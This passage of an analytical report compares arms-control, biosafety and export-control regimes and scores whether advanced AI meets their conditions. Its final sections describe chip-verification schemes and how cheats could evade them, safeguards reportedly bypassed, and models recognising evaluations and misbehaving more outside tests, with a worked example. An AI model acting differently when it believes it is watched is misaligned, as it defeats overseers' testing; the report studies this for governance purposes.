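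He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors already had safe ways to prevent such men from infecting their children. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child was born in 2019.

Several scientists had known beforehand. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved, but remained an adviser for months. At least three researchers at Stanford University knew of the plans, and some urged He Jiankui to stop or to get proper ethical approval. Stanford later cleared them of misconduct. None of these scientists made the project public, partly because it wasn't clear whom they should tell. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended a confidential way to report such work.

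Chinese guidelines had banned the use of edited embryos in pregnancies since 2003, but they carried no serious penalty. A court found that He Jiankui's team had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime from March 2021.

The norm against implanting edited embryos has probably stopped other scientists. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to implant them, but held back after Russian officials called it premature. By 2020, at least 70 countries prohibited the practice.

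Investors are now testing the limit. In 2025 an American company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe, and another, Manhattan Genomics, also set out to prevent inherited disease by editing embryos. Preventive says it will not attempt a pregnancy unless its research shows that the method is safe. In May 2025 three associations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Congress has repeatedly barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials, but the ban lapses unless Congress renews it.

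The norm's grade is "partial" because it aims to prevent all such births, but three occurred, and the scientists who knew did not stop them.

### Mirror life

Proteins and DNA can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which might become longer-lasting drugs because the body struggles to break them down. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that hoped to build whole mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

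In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, warned against creating it. Immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, and the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. The scientists thought that someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years. In 2025 two of them wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

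Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers answered the scientists' call in February 2025, at a meeting to mark Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. They signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium. Ireland reports that no major scientific body had declared a moratorium by February 2026, which disappointed some biosecurity experts.

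People disagree mainly about the steps that lead towards a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, could make drugs in a test tube but would also bring a living mirror cell much closer. The UK government's *Mirror life* separates individual molecules from anything that can replicate itself. That distinction protects drug research, but it also permits the ribosome. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that governments need to discuss further which enabling technologies to control.

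The July 2026 American policy counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies can't fund it. Several other American funders have also refused to pay for it. But Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had passed a law against creating mirror organisms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board had advised in March that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

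Nobody has breached the limit, but this is weak evidence that it works, because nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. Still, some researchers gave up a goal they had spent years on, based on uncertain evidence. Computer simulations suggest that few antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but it is less clear that the bacteria could evade immune systems.

### Which conditions held?

The cases suggest five conditions under which scientists keep to their own limits.

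| Case | Small community | Common funder | Short halt with an exit | Low commercial reward | Binding rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Yes | No | No | No, because of nuclear power | No |
| Fission, 1940 | Yes | No | No | Yes, during the war | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Largely | Yes | At first | Yes |
| H5N1 | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes, for funded work |
| Genome editing | No | No | No | No | In many countries |
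| Mirror life | Yes | No, but several refuse | No | Mostly | In part |

A limit is more likely to hold in a small community because each extra laboratory is another that might break it. If each laboratory has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a limit, and each decides independently, the chance that all of them keep it is 90 per cent for two laboratories, 60 per cent for ten and 8 per cent for fifty. But the 1939 limit on publishing failed even though only two teams were doing the key experiment. A single paper was enough to end the secret for everyone, whereas if one biologist had broken the 1974 halt, the others would still have had reason to keep to it.

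Scientists compete for credit as well as money. Szilard came to see this and proposed extra pay for young physicists who held back their papers. Breit's promise to preserve publication dates addressed the same concern for less money. The standing of the people asking may also have mattered, since Joliot-Curie's team would have taken the 1939 plan more seriously if it had come from Fermi.

A common funder makes a voluntary limit easier to enforce, and the lack of one helps explain why genome editing is so hard to control. Since 1996, American law has barred federal funding for research that harms embryos, so the NIH has no grants for such work to withdraw. Companies can raise the money privately, and they expect to sell the result.

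Scientists give up less in a short halt than in an indefinite one. The biologists of 1974 knew that a conference would soon decide what they could do next, and the flu researchers had an end date, even though they moved it. The secrecy of 1940 is an exception. It had no fixed end and still held, but the physicists feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

Binding rules help explain why a limit lasts, though not why scientists accepted it before the rules existed. They matter most when the work becomes profitable or attracts people who never agreed to the limit. The two scientists writing in Think Global Health concluded that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" for mirror life, because once someone can build a mirror bacterium, removing its built-in safeguards would take only moderate training.

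## Which regimes collapsed or were evaded, and what did they have in common?

A limit that scientists impose on themselves can end when a single laboratory ignores it. Treaties and export controls are harder to break, but they have failed in four main ways.

| Route | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exit | A member leaves under the treaty's own terms, or the members let it expire | The Washington Naval Treaty; the ABM, INF and New START treaties; the mine-ban withdrawals |
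| Secret violation | Someone breaks the rule and hides it | The Soviet biological weapons programme; He Jiankui's edited embryos |
| Private suppliers | Companies or smugglers sell what governments have agreed to withhold | A. Q. Khan's nuclear network |
| Diffusion | So many outsiders have the technology that withholding it achieves little | American encryption controls; the drone trade |

Some regimes failed by more than one route. Russia secretly broke the INF Treaty before the United States legally left it. The interwar submarine rules don't fit any of the four routes, because navies broke them openly in wartime.

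### Legal exit: three nuclear treaties

Between 2002 and 2026 the United States left two nuclear treaties with Russia, and a third expired without a replacement. American officials gave different reasons each time, but they always mentioned countries the treaty did not bind.

The ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. Perkovich writes that Russia was complying, but American officials wanted defences against missiles from Iran, North Korea or other "rogue" states. In 2018 President Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and presented Russia's new weapons as a response to American missile defences.

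The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. The United States complained for five years without changing Russia's behaviour, then left the treaty in August 2019. President Trump also objected that China was free to build such missiles. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because it thought the military balance had turned against it since 1987.

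New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in inspections and data exchanges in February 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, so it had to end on 5 February 2026. Putin had proposed that both countries informally keep to its limits for one more year, and Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

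The day after the treaty expired, the American under secretary for arms control explained why his government wanted a different agreement. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, gave three main reasons:

- China was building up its arsenal without any limits and was on track to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.
- New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which number in the thousands.
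- It did not cover Russia's new cruise missile and torpedo either.

If Putin's account of the new weapons is true, the end of the ABM Treaty helped undermine New START. But he also had a motive to blame the United States for weapons that Russia may have wanted anyway.

The growth of China's nuclear arsenal is a serious reason to want a wider treaty, but a weaker one for dropping the old limits in the meantime. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, argue that it has made two-country treaties inadequate. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that if the United States began a build-up, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster. China refused to join talks, saying that the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first.

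Neither side is known to have exceeded the limits since they expired. Russia's foreign minister said in February that Russia would observe them for as long as the United States did. But the United States is preparing for a possible buildup. Congress has funded the reopening of missile tubes on submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on land-based missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

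On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no limits. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes that each country pledge to deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers. He puts the United States at 659, Russia at 540 and China at about 492, so none would have to cut any. The American and Russian totals date from September 2022, when the two governments last exchanged them. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, this would be a shallow agreement, but Lewis intends it only to buy time for talks.

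### Private suppliers: the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, where he ran the country's enrichment programme. European companies sold him many of the parts, often legally, because export control lists covered few individual components. From about 1987, Khan and his partners also used these contacts to sell centrifuge technology.

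| Buyer | First dealings | What the network supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 | Centrifuge drawings and samples, and later parts for about 500 machines |
| North Korea | 1990s | About two dozen centrifuges |
| Libya | 1997 | 20 centrifuges, parts for 200 more, uranium gas and a nuclear weapon design |

Libya also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. A Malaysian factory made thousands of parts for them, and the company that ran it said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Trading companies in Dubai hid the real buyer. Workshops in Turkey and South Africa worked on other equipment. Several of the organisers were European engineers.

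The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules failed to stop this trade for several reasons. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were not members and had weak export laws. A single metal tube or electric motor looked like ordinary industrial equipment, so a customs officer inspecting one shipment might find nothing suspicious. Membership did not stop the trade either, since Switzerland, South Africa and eventually Turkey all belonged to the group. Khan also had the protection of a state that had never signed the NPT.

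American and British intelligence agencies exposed the network after watching it for several years. In October 2003, officials diverted a ship called the *BBC China* to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya, which was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, announced in December that it would give up its weapons programmes. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. That April, the UN Security Council required every country to control exports of such goods and to outlaw private trafficking in them.

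The damage from Khan's network depended on what each buyer could already do. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, much of its equipment was still in boxes. Iran had more engineers and based its first centrifuges on Khan's design. North Korea already had another route to a bomb, through plutonium. The network saved its customers years of work, but none of them could buy a finished programme.

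### Diffusion: encryption export controls

Encryption software can cross a border as a file, whereas Khan's customers still needed machines that someone could intercept. The American government had treated encryption as a munition since the 1950s, when hardly anyone outside government used it. In the 1970s, banks and computer companies began to need it, and academic researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key.

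The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, feared that strong encryption would spread. Vermeer recounts that the agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding encryption research. In 1979 the agency began talking openly with academics, and the two sides agreed that some research needed a security review. That agreement broke down over the next two decades as business use of encryption grew and companies felt excluded from decisions.

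The controls relied on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In the 1990s companies could easily get permission to export software with 40-bit keys, but stronger products usually needed individual approval. Netscape, for example, offered a 128-bit browser to Americans and a 40-bit one to most foreigners. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could try about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

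| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁰ years |

Faster computers therefore made the permitted software useless for protecting secrets. Strong encryption had also left the country by then. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters printed PGP's source code in books, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

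In 1993 the US government proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but left a copy of each key with the authorities. Companies and civil liberties groups opposed it, and few foreign customers wanted a product that American officials could unlock. In 1996 a National Academies panel concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks.

The courts were divided. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his encryption code, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. In another case, a Washington judge let the government block the export of a disk containing code that anyone could legally export in a book. In January 2000, before the courts settled the question, the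 government allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review.

Foreign competition probably mattered more than the lawsuits. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so refusing a licence often just gave the sale to a foreign company.

The grade for the encryption controls is "temporary". Vermeer concludes that they very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but determined users, probably the people the NSA worried about most, could still get it. The controls also did lasting damage because engineers had built weak "export-grade" encryption into common standards. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick modern websites and browsers into using it.

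### What the failures had in common

In most of these cases, the pressure came from someone the rule did not bind. China was outside the INF and New START treaties, Malaysia's factories were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and foreign programmers were outside American law. Russia's neighbours left the Mine Ban Treaty because of Russia, which never joined. The largest military powers were outside the mine ban from the start. The other rules covered the main actors when governments wrote them, but then the technology or the balance of power changed.

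Two failures are clear exceptions, because bringing in more countries would not have prevented them. Japan was a full member of the naval treaties when it ended them, and the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start.

### Twelve cases against nine conditions

The matrix below compares the twelve cases while each regime was in force. "Part" means a condition held only to some degree, or only for some actors or years. A dash means the condition doesn't apply or there is too little evidence to judge it. Civilian regimes count as meeting the military condition if they didn't require armed forces to give up anything important.

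| Case | Grade | Few key actors | Limited military utility | Separable uses | Verifiable | Testable | Industry support | Substitutes | Great-power backing | Scientific agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation licensing | Durable | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Durable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part |
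| Blinding-laser ban | Durable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| NPT | Partial | Part | No | Part | Part | – | Part | Part | Yes | – |
| BWC | Partial | No | Part | No | No | – | No | Part | Part | – |
| CWC | Partial | Part | Part | Part | Part | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Partial | No | Part | Yes | Part | – | – | Part | No | – |
| Genome-editing norm | Partial | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part | Yes | Part | Part |
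| Washington Naval Treaty | Temporary | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | – | – | Part | Yes | – |
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium | Temporary | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Encryption controls | Temporary | Part | No | No | Part | Part | No | No | Part | No |
| Interwar submarine rules | Failed | Part | No | No | Part | – | – | No | Part | – |

Scoring the grades makes the pattern easier to see. Each "yes" counts as 1, each "part" as 0.5 and each "no" as 0, and dashes are excluded. For limited military utility, the three durable cases average 1 and the four temporary or failed ones average (0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.125, a gap of 0.875. The right-hand column below shows the gaps after changing one disputed grade, the one for the blinding-laser ban.

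| Condition | Gap | Gap if the laser ban is graded "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Limited military utility | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Industry support | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Substitutes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Separable uses | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Scientific agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Great-power backing | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Testable before release | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Verifiable compliance | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Few key actors | 0.08 | −0.05 |

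The durable regimes differ most from those that ended or failed in whether the technology had limited military use, industry supported the regime, and substitutes were available. Regimes in both groups commonly had few key actors, verifiable compliance and great-power backing. The Washington Naval Treaty had all three and still lasted only 14 years. The recombinant-DNA moratorium, one of the four regimes that ended or failed, was meant to be temporary.

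The matrix can't separate the effects of the nine conditions. Even if each condition were simply met or not met, there would be 512 possible combinations, and the matrix contains at most twelve of them. Some gaps also rest on very few cases, such as the one for industry support, which is based on two durable regimes and two temporary ones.

The conditions also overlap. Blinding lasers had little military utility partly because dazzlers were a substitute, so the ban gets two "yes" entries for one fact. Two of the three durable regimes govern civilian products, which almost automatically meet the condition of low military utility. The largest gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between civilian products and weapons.

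Knowing how a case ended can also influence the coding. The Montreal Protocol gets a "yes" for substitutes, but someone coding it in 1987, when many replacements were not yet on sale, might have written "part". Using coders who don't know the outcomes would help, but they are hard to find for cases this famous.

The blinding-laser ban has the most disputable grade. If armies never intended to use such lasers, the ban changed nothing and should count as "failed". With that grade, industry support replaces limited military utility as the condition with the largest gap, and having few key actors becomes slightly more common among the regimes that ended or failed. The same three conditions still have the largest gaps, but regrading this one ban changes their order.

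## Does advanced AI meet the technical and military conditions?

Five of the nine conditions depend largely on the technology itself: few key actors, limited military utility, separable uses, verifiable compliance and testability before release. On each of them, advanced AI gets one of three scores:

- Met: AI resembles the historical cases with a "yes" in the matrix.
- Partly met: the condition holds only to some degree, or only for some models or companies.
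- Not met: AI resembles the cases with a "no".

The scores describe only what was possible in December 2026. AI changes quickly, so the table also lists evidence that would change each score.

| Condition | Score | Closest historical case | What would change the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few key actors | Partly met | NPT | Met if open-weight models fell years behind; not met if they drew level |
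| Limited military utility | Not met | Interwar submarine rules | Partly met if armed forces tried AI and found that other tools did as well |
| Separable uses | Not met | Encryption controls | Partly met if developers could remove a dangerous skill from a large model without harming related ones |
| Verifiable compliance | Partly met | NPT | Met if monitoring devices withstood attacks by expert testers; not met if companies could train leading models on scattered, ordinary computers |
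| Testable before release | Partly met | Recombinant-DNA moratorium | Met if test results predicted behaviour in use for several generations of models; not met if models often performed below their real ability in tests |

### Few leaders, many followers

Only a handful of companies build the strongest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts six in the top tier of a March 2026 ranking based on users' votes: Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI from the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek from China. Their ratings ran from 1,503 down to 1,424 on a scale borrowed from chess, and a gap of 79 points means that users prefer the higher-rated model about 61 per cent of the time.

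Chip production is at least as concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that three companies (TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States) dominated advanced chip manufacturing in 2023, and that fewer than two dozen plants made these chips. China has its own supplier, Huawei, but is well behind. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Staying among the leaders is also expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

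By these counts, AI looks like the CFC industry before the Montreal Protocol, but the list of companies keeps changing. In December 2026, the best open-weight model came from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and the best American one came from Amazon. Neither company was among the six in March.

Open-weight models also follow the leaders closely. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of the first proprietary model with the same score and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release. These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released.

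Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average of four months for early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, since developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or not. For hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure.

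As prices fall, more people can use each AI ability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of 5 to 10 times a year. Both estimates cover the cost of running a model, not of training one, so they don't show how many companies can create a new ability.

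Advanced AI therefore partly meets the condition. A rule about the newest models, such as a test before release, needs the consent of a few companies and two governments. A rule meant to prevent anyone from ever having an ability would also have to bind every open-weight developer within months.

### Military and cyber uses

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 companies and government agencies. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work by itself and that about four intrusions succeeded. That success rate is low, but automation lets a small team attack many targets at once.

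The tools have improved since then. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, one of them 27 years old, across every major operating system and browser. Dodge and Hochberg probably go too far in concluding that a single firm can now produce more offensive cyber capability than states can. They note that reviewers had checked only about 198 of the flaws by hand, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in exploiting flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

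Governments that never intend to attack anyone also have a reason to want these models, because the best protection against an attack run by AI may be a better AI model. A country that gave up poison gas could still protect itself with gas masks.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is more direct evidence of how much one government values its freedom to use AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic sought assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

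Anthropic challenged two such designations, made under different laws, in court and got opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

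The government may have objected more to a supplier setting the limits than to the limits themselves, and it might accept similar limits it chose itself. Even so, a government that refuses restrictions from its own supplier is unlikely to accept them from a rival without getting much in return. Armed forces gave up blinding lasers when they had hardly begun to want them, but they and their intelligence services already use AI and are paying for more, so the condition is not met.

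### Can developers remove the dangerous uses?

Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit what the model could do. It took material about cyberattacks out of the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so removing the material undid 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

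The likely reason is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Someone who understands a flaw well enough to repair it can usually exploit it too. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, has also helped defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to fight off a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

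Narrower knowledge may be easier to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of a model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts. But the model had 6.9 billion parameters, compared with about 3 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it could still use dangerous information that a user gave it.

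A company that keeps the weights on its own machines can also choose its users or filter their requests. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software. This blocked everyone else's beneficial uses along with the harmful ones. In June 2026 Anthropic released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with filters that sent some requests to a weaker model.

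Researchers at Amazon reportedly found ways around the safeguards. Dodge and Hochberg write that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and that Anthropic withdrew them. But a successor, Fable 5.1, was publicly available by September.

AI does not meet this condition. Filters on closed models stop some misuse, so the condition could reasonably be scored as partly met for those models alone. But the protection lasts only until an open-weight model catches up, which takes roughly half a year for hacking. The encryption controls got the same score for the same weakness, because foreign programmers could supply what American companies withheld.

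### What inspectors could check

Because model weights are easy to copy, most verification proposals focus on chips. Ansari gives three reasons for this focus. Large training runs need so much power that outsiders can detect them, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and the number of calculations in a training run roughly indicates what the model will be able to do.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that known chips did what their owner declared and that nobody is using a large number of hidden ones. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checking: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. These checks would cover only projects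 that use thousands of chips for months.

One method works like a financial audit. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 20 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its owner declares jobs that add up to 6.8 million. At that rate, the undeclared 400,000 chip-hours a month would take 50 months to reach the limit. Inspectors check the declared jobs by re-running a random sample on computers that both sides trust. If 5 per cent of the declared jobs are false, re-running 60 jobs gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false one.

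The audit is weaker if the owner has 50 such data centres and can link them, because their combined unexplained time is then enough for a banned training run in a single month. Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites, and they recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. According to Ansari, the largest models that companies have so far trained across continents over ordinary internet connections have 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

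Checking a chip's location would be simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. The method would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key and answered from elsewhere.

Ansari rated 20 such methods by how close they are to use. The table compares five of them.

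| What inspectors want to know | Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips a known data centre has | Visits and audits | Usable now | Visits take many inspectors and are not continuous |
| Whether someone is hiding a large data centre | Power records and heat images | Usable now, roughly | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Where a chip is | Timed replies | Near-term | Stolen keys |
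| How much computing a chip has done | A meter built into the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| How a company trained a model | Saved snapshots, partly re-run | Needs research | Both sides must trust the computers used |

The methods a treaty would need most are therefore the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough chips. If work began now, the meters would be in enough chips between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and chip production may have spread to more countries by then. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one add-on device for existing chips in under two years.

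Any such system also has to account for smuggled chips. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening, according to PBS News. Buyers can also use chips remotely without smuggling them, and in 2024 Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought to use restricted chips through cloud services.

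### The case that inspection cannot work

Dodge and Hochberg, a security scholar and a physicist who has founded chip companies, argue that meaningful inspection of AI is impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". (According to a footnote, Claude drafted most of the passage containing this example.) They say that chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity are no easier to inspect or cap. They also expect any treaty to bind only the United States, because American courts would enforce it and China's leaders would ignore it, as Germany ignored the limits in the Versailles treaty. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China AI chips.

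They are right about models in use, because an inspector walking through a data centre can't tell whether a model is writing a phishing campaign or a legal brief. But many proposed rules cover how a company trains a model or tests it before wide release. To check compliance with those rules, inspectors need to know which model, data and code ran on which chips. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers to work against a state that is determined to cheat, so the case for them doesn't depend on China's courts.

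Dodge and Hochberg's own policy, export controls, also requires knowing where the chips are. If nobody can track chips well enough for a treaty, smugglers will get them past export controls too, and Dodge and Hochberg admit that this already happens. They could fairly answer that an embargo needs less precision, because it slows a rival down even if some chips get through, whereas a country that trusts a treaty its rival is evading may fall behind without knowing it. But the smuggling happened where nobody inspected the chips after their sale, so it doesn't show that inspections would fail.

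Baker and colleagues themselves expect that cheats could get around the chip-based layers until research advances, and they say it is unclear how effective the other layers would be. Inspectors would also see commercial and military secrets, and most of the equipment that might protect those secrets has not been built.

Advanced AI partly meets the verifiability condition, because inspectors could already count the chips in known data centres. But they could miss whatever a government had not declared, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq before 1991.

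### Do tests reveal the dangers?

Tests of what a model can do are already useful. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it had seen the model's hacking ability before release. Government testers can also rank models. CAISI, which tests AI for the US government, found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. But these tests don't stay useful for long. Stanford HAI reports that models take only months to master tests that were meant to be hard for years. A test also shows only the minimum a model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities than the testers did.

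It is harder to predict what a model will do with its abilities. In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluation group, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of their training or safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the claim will become less reassuring as models improve.

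AI models are difficult to test partly because they can recognise a test and may behave differently in it, whereas a drug has the same effect in a trial as it does afterwards. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tasks it classifies as likely tests and in 20 per cent of the others. If it classifies 96 per cent of the testers' scenarios as likely tests, the testers will see it misbehave in about 1.8 per cent of scenarios (0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 20). If it classifies only 10 per cent of real tasks as likely tests, it will misbehave in about 18 per cent of real tasks.

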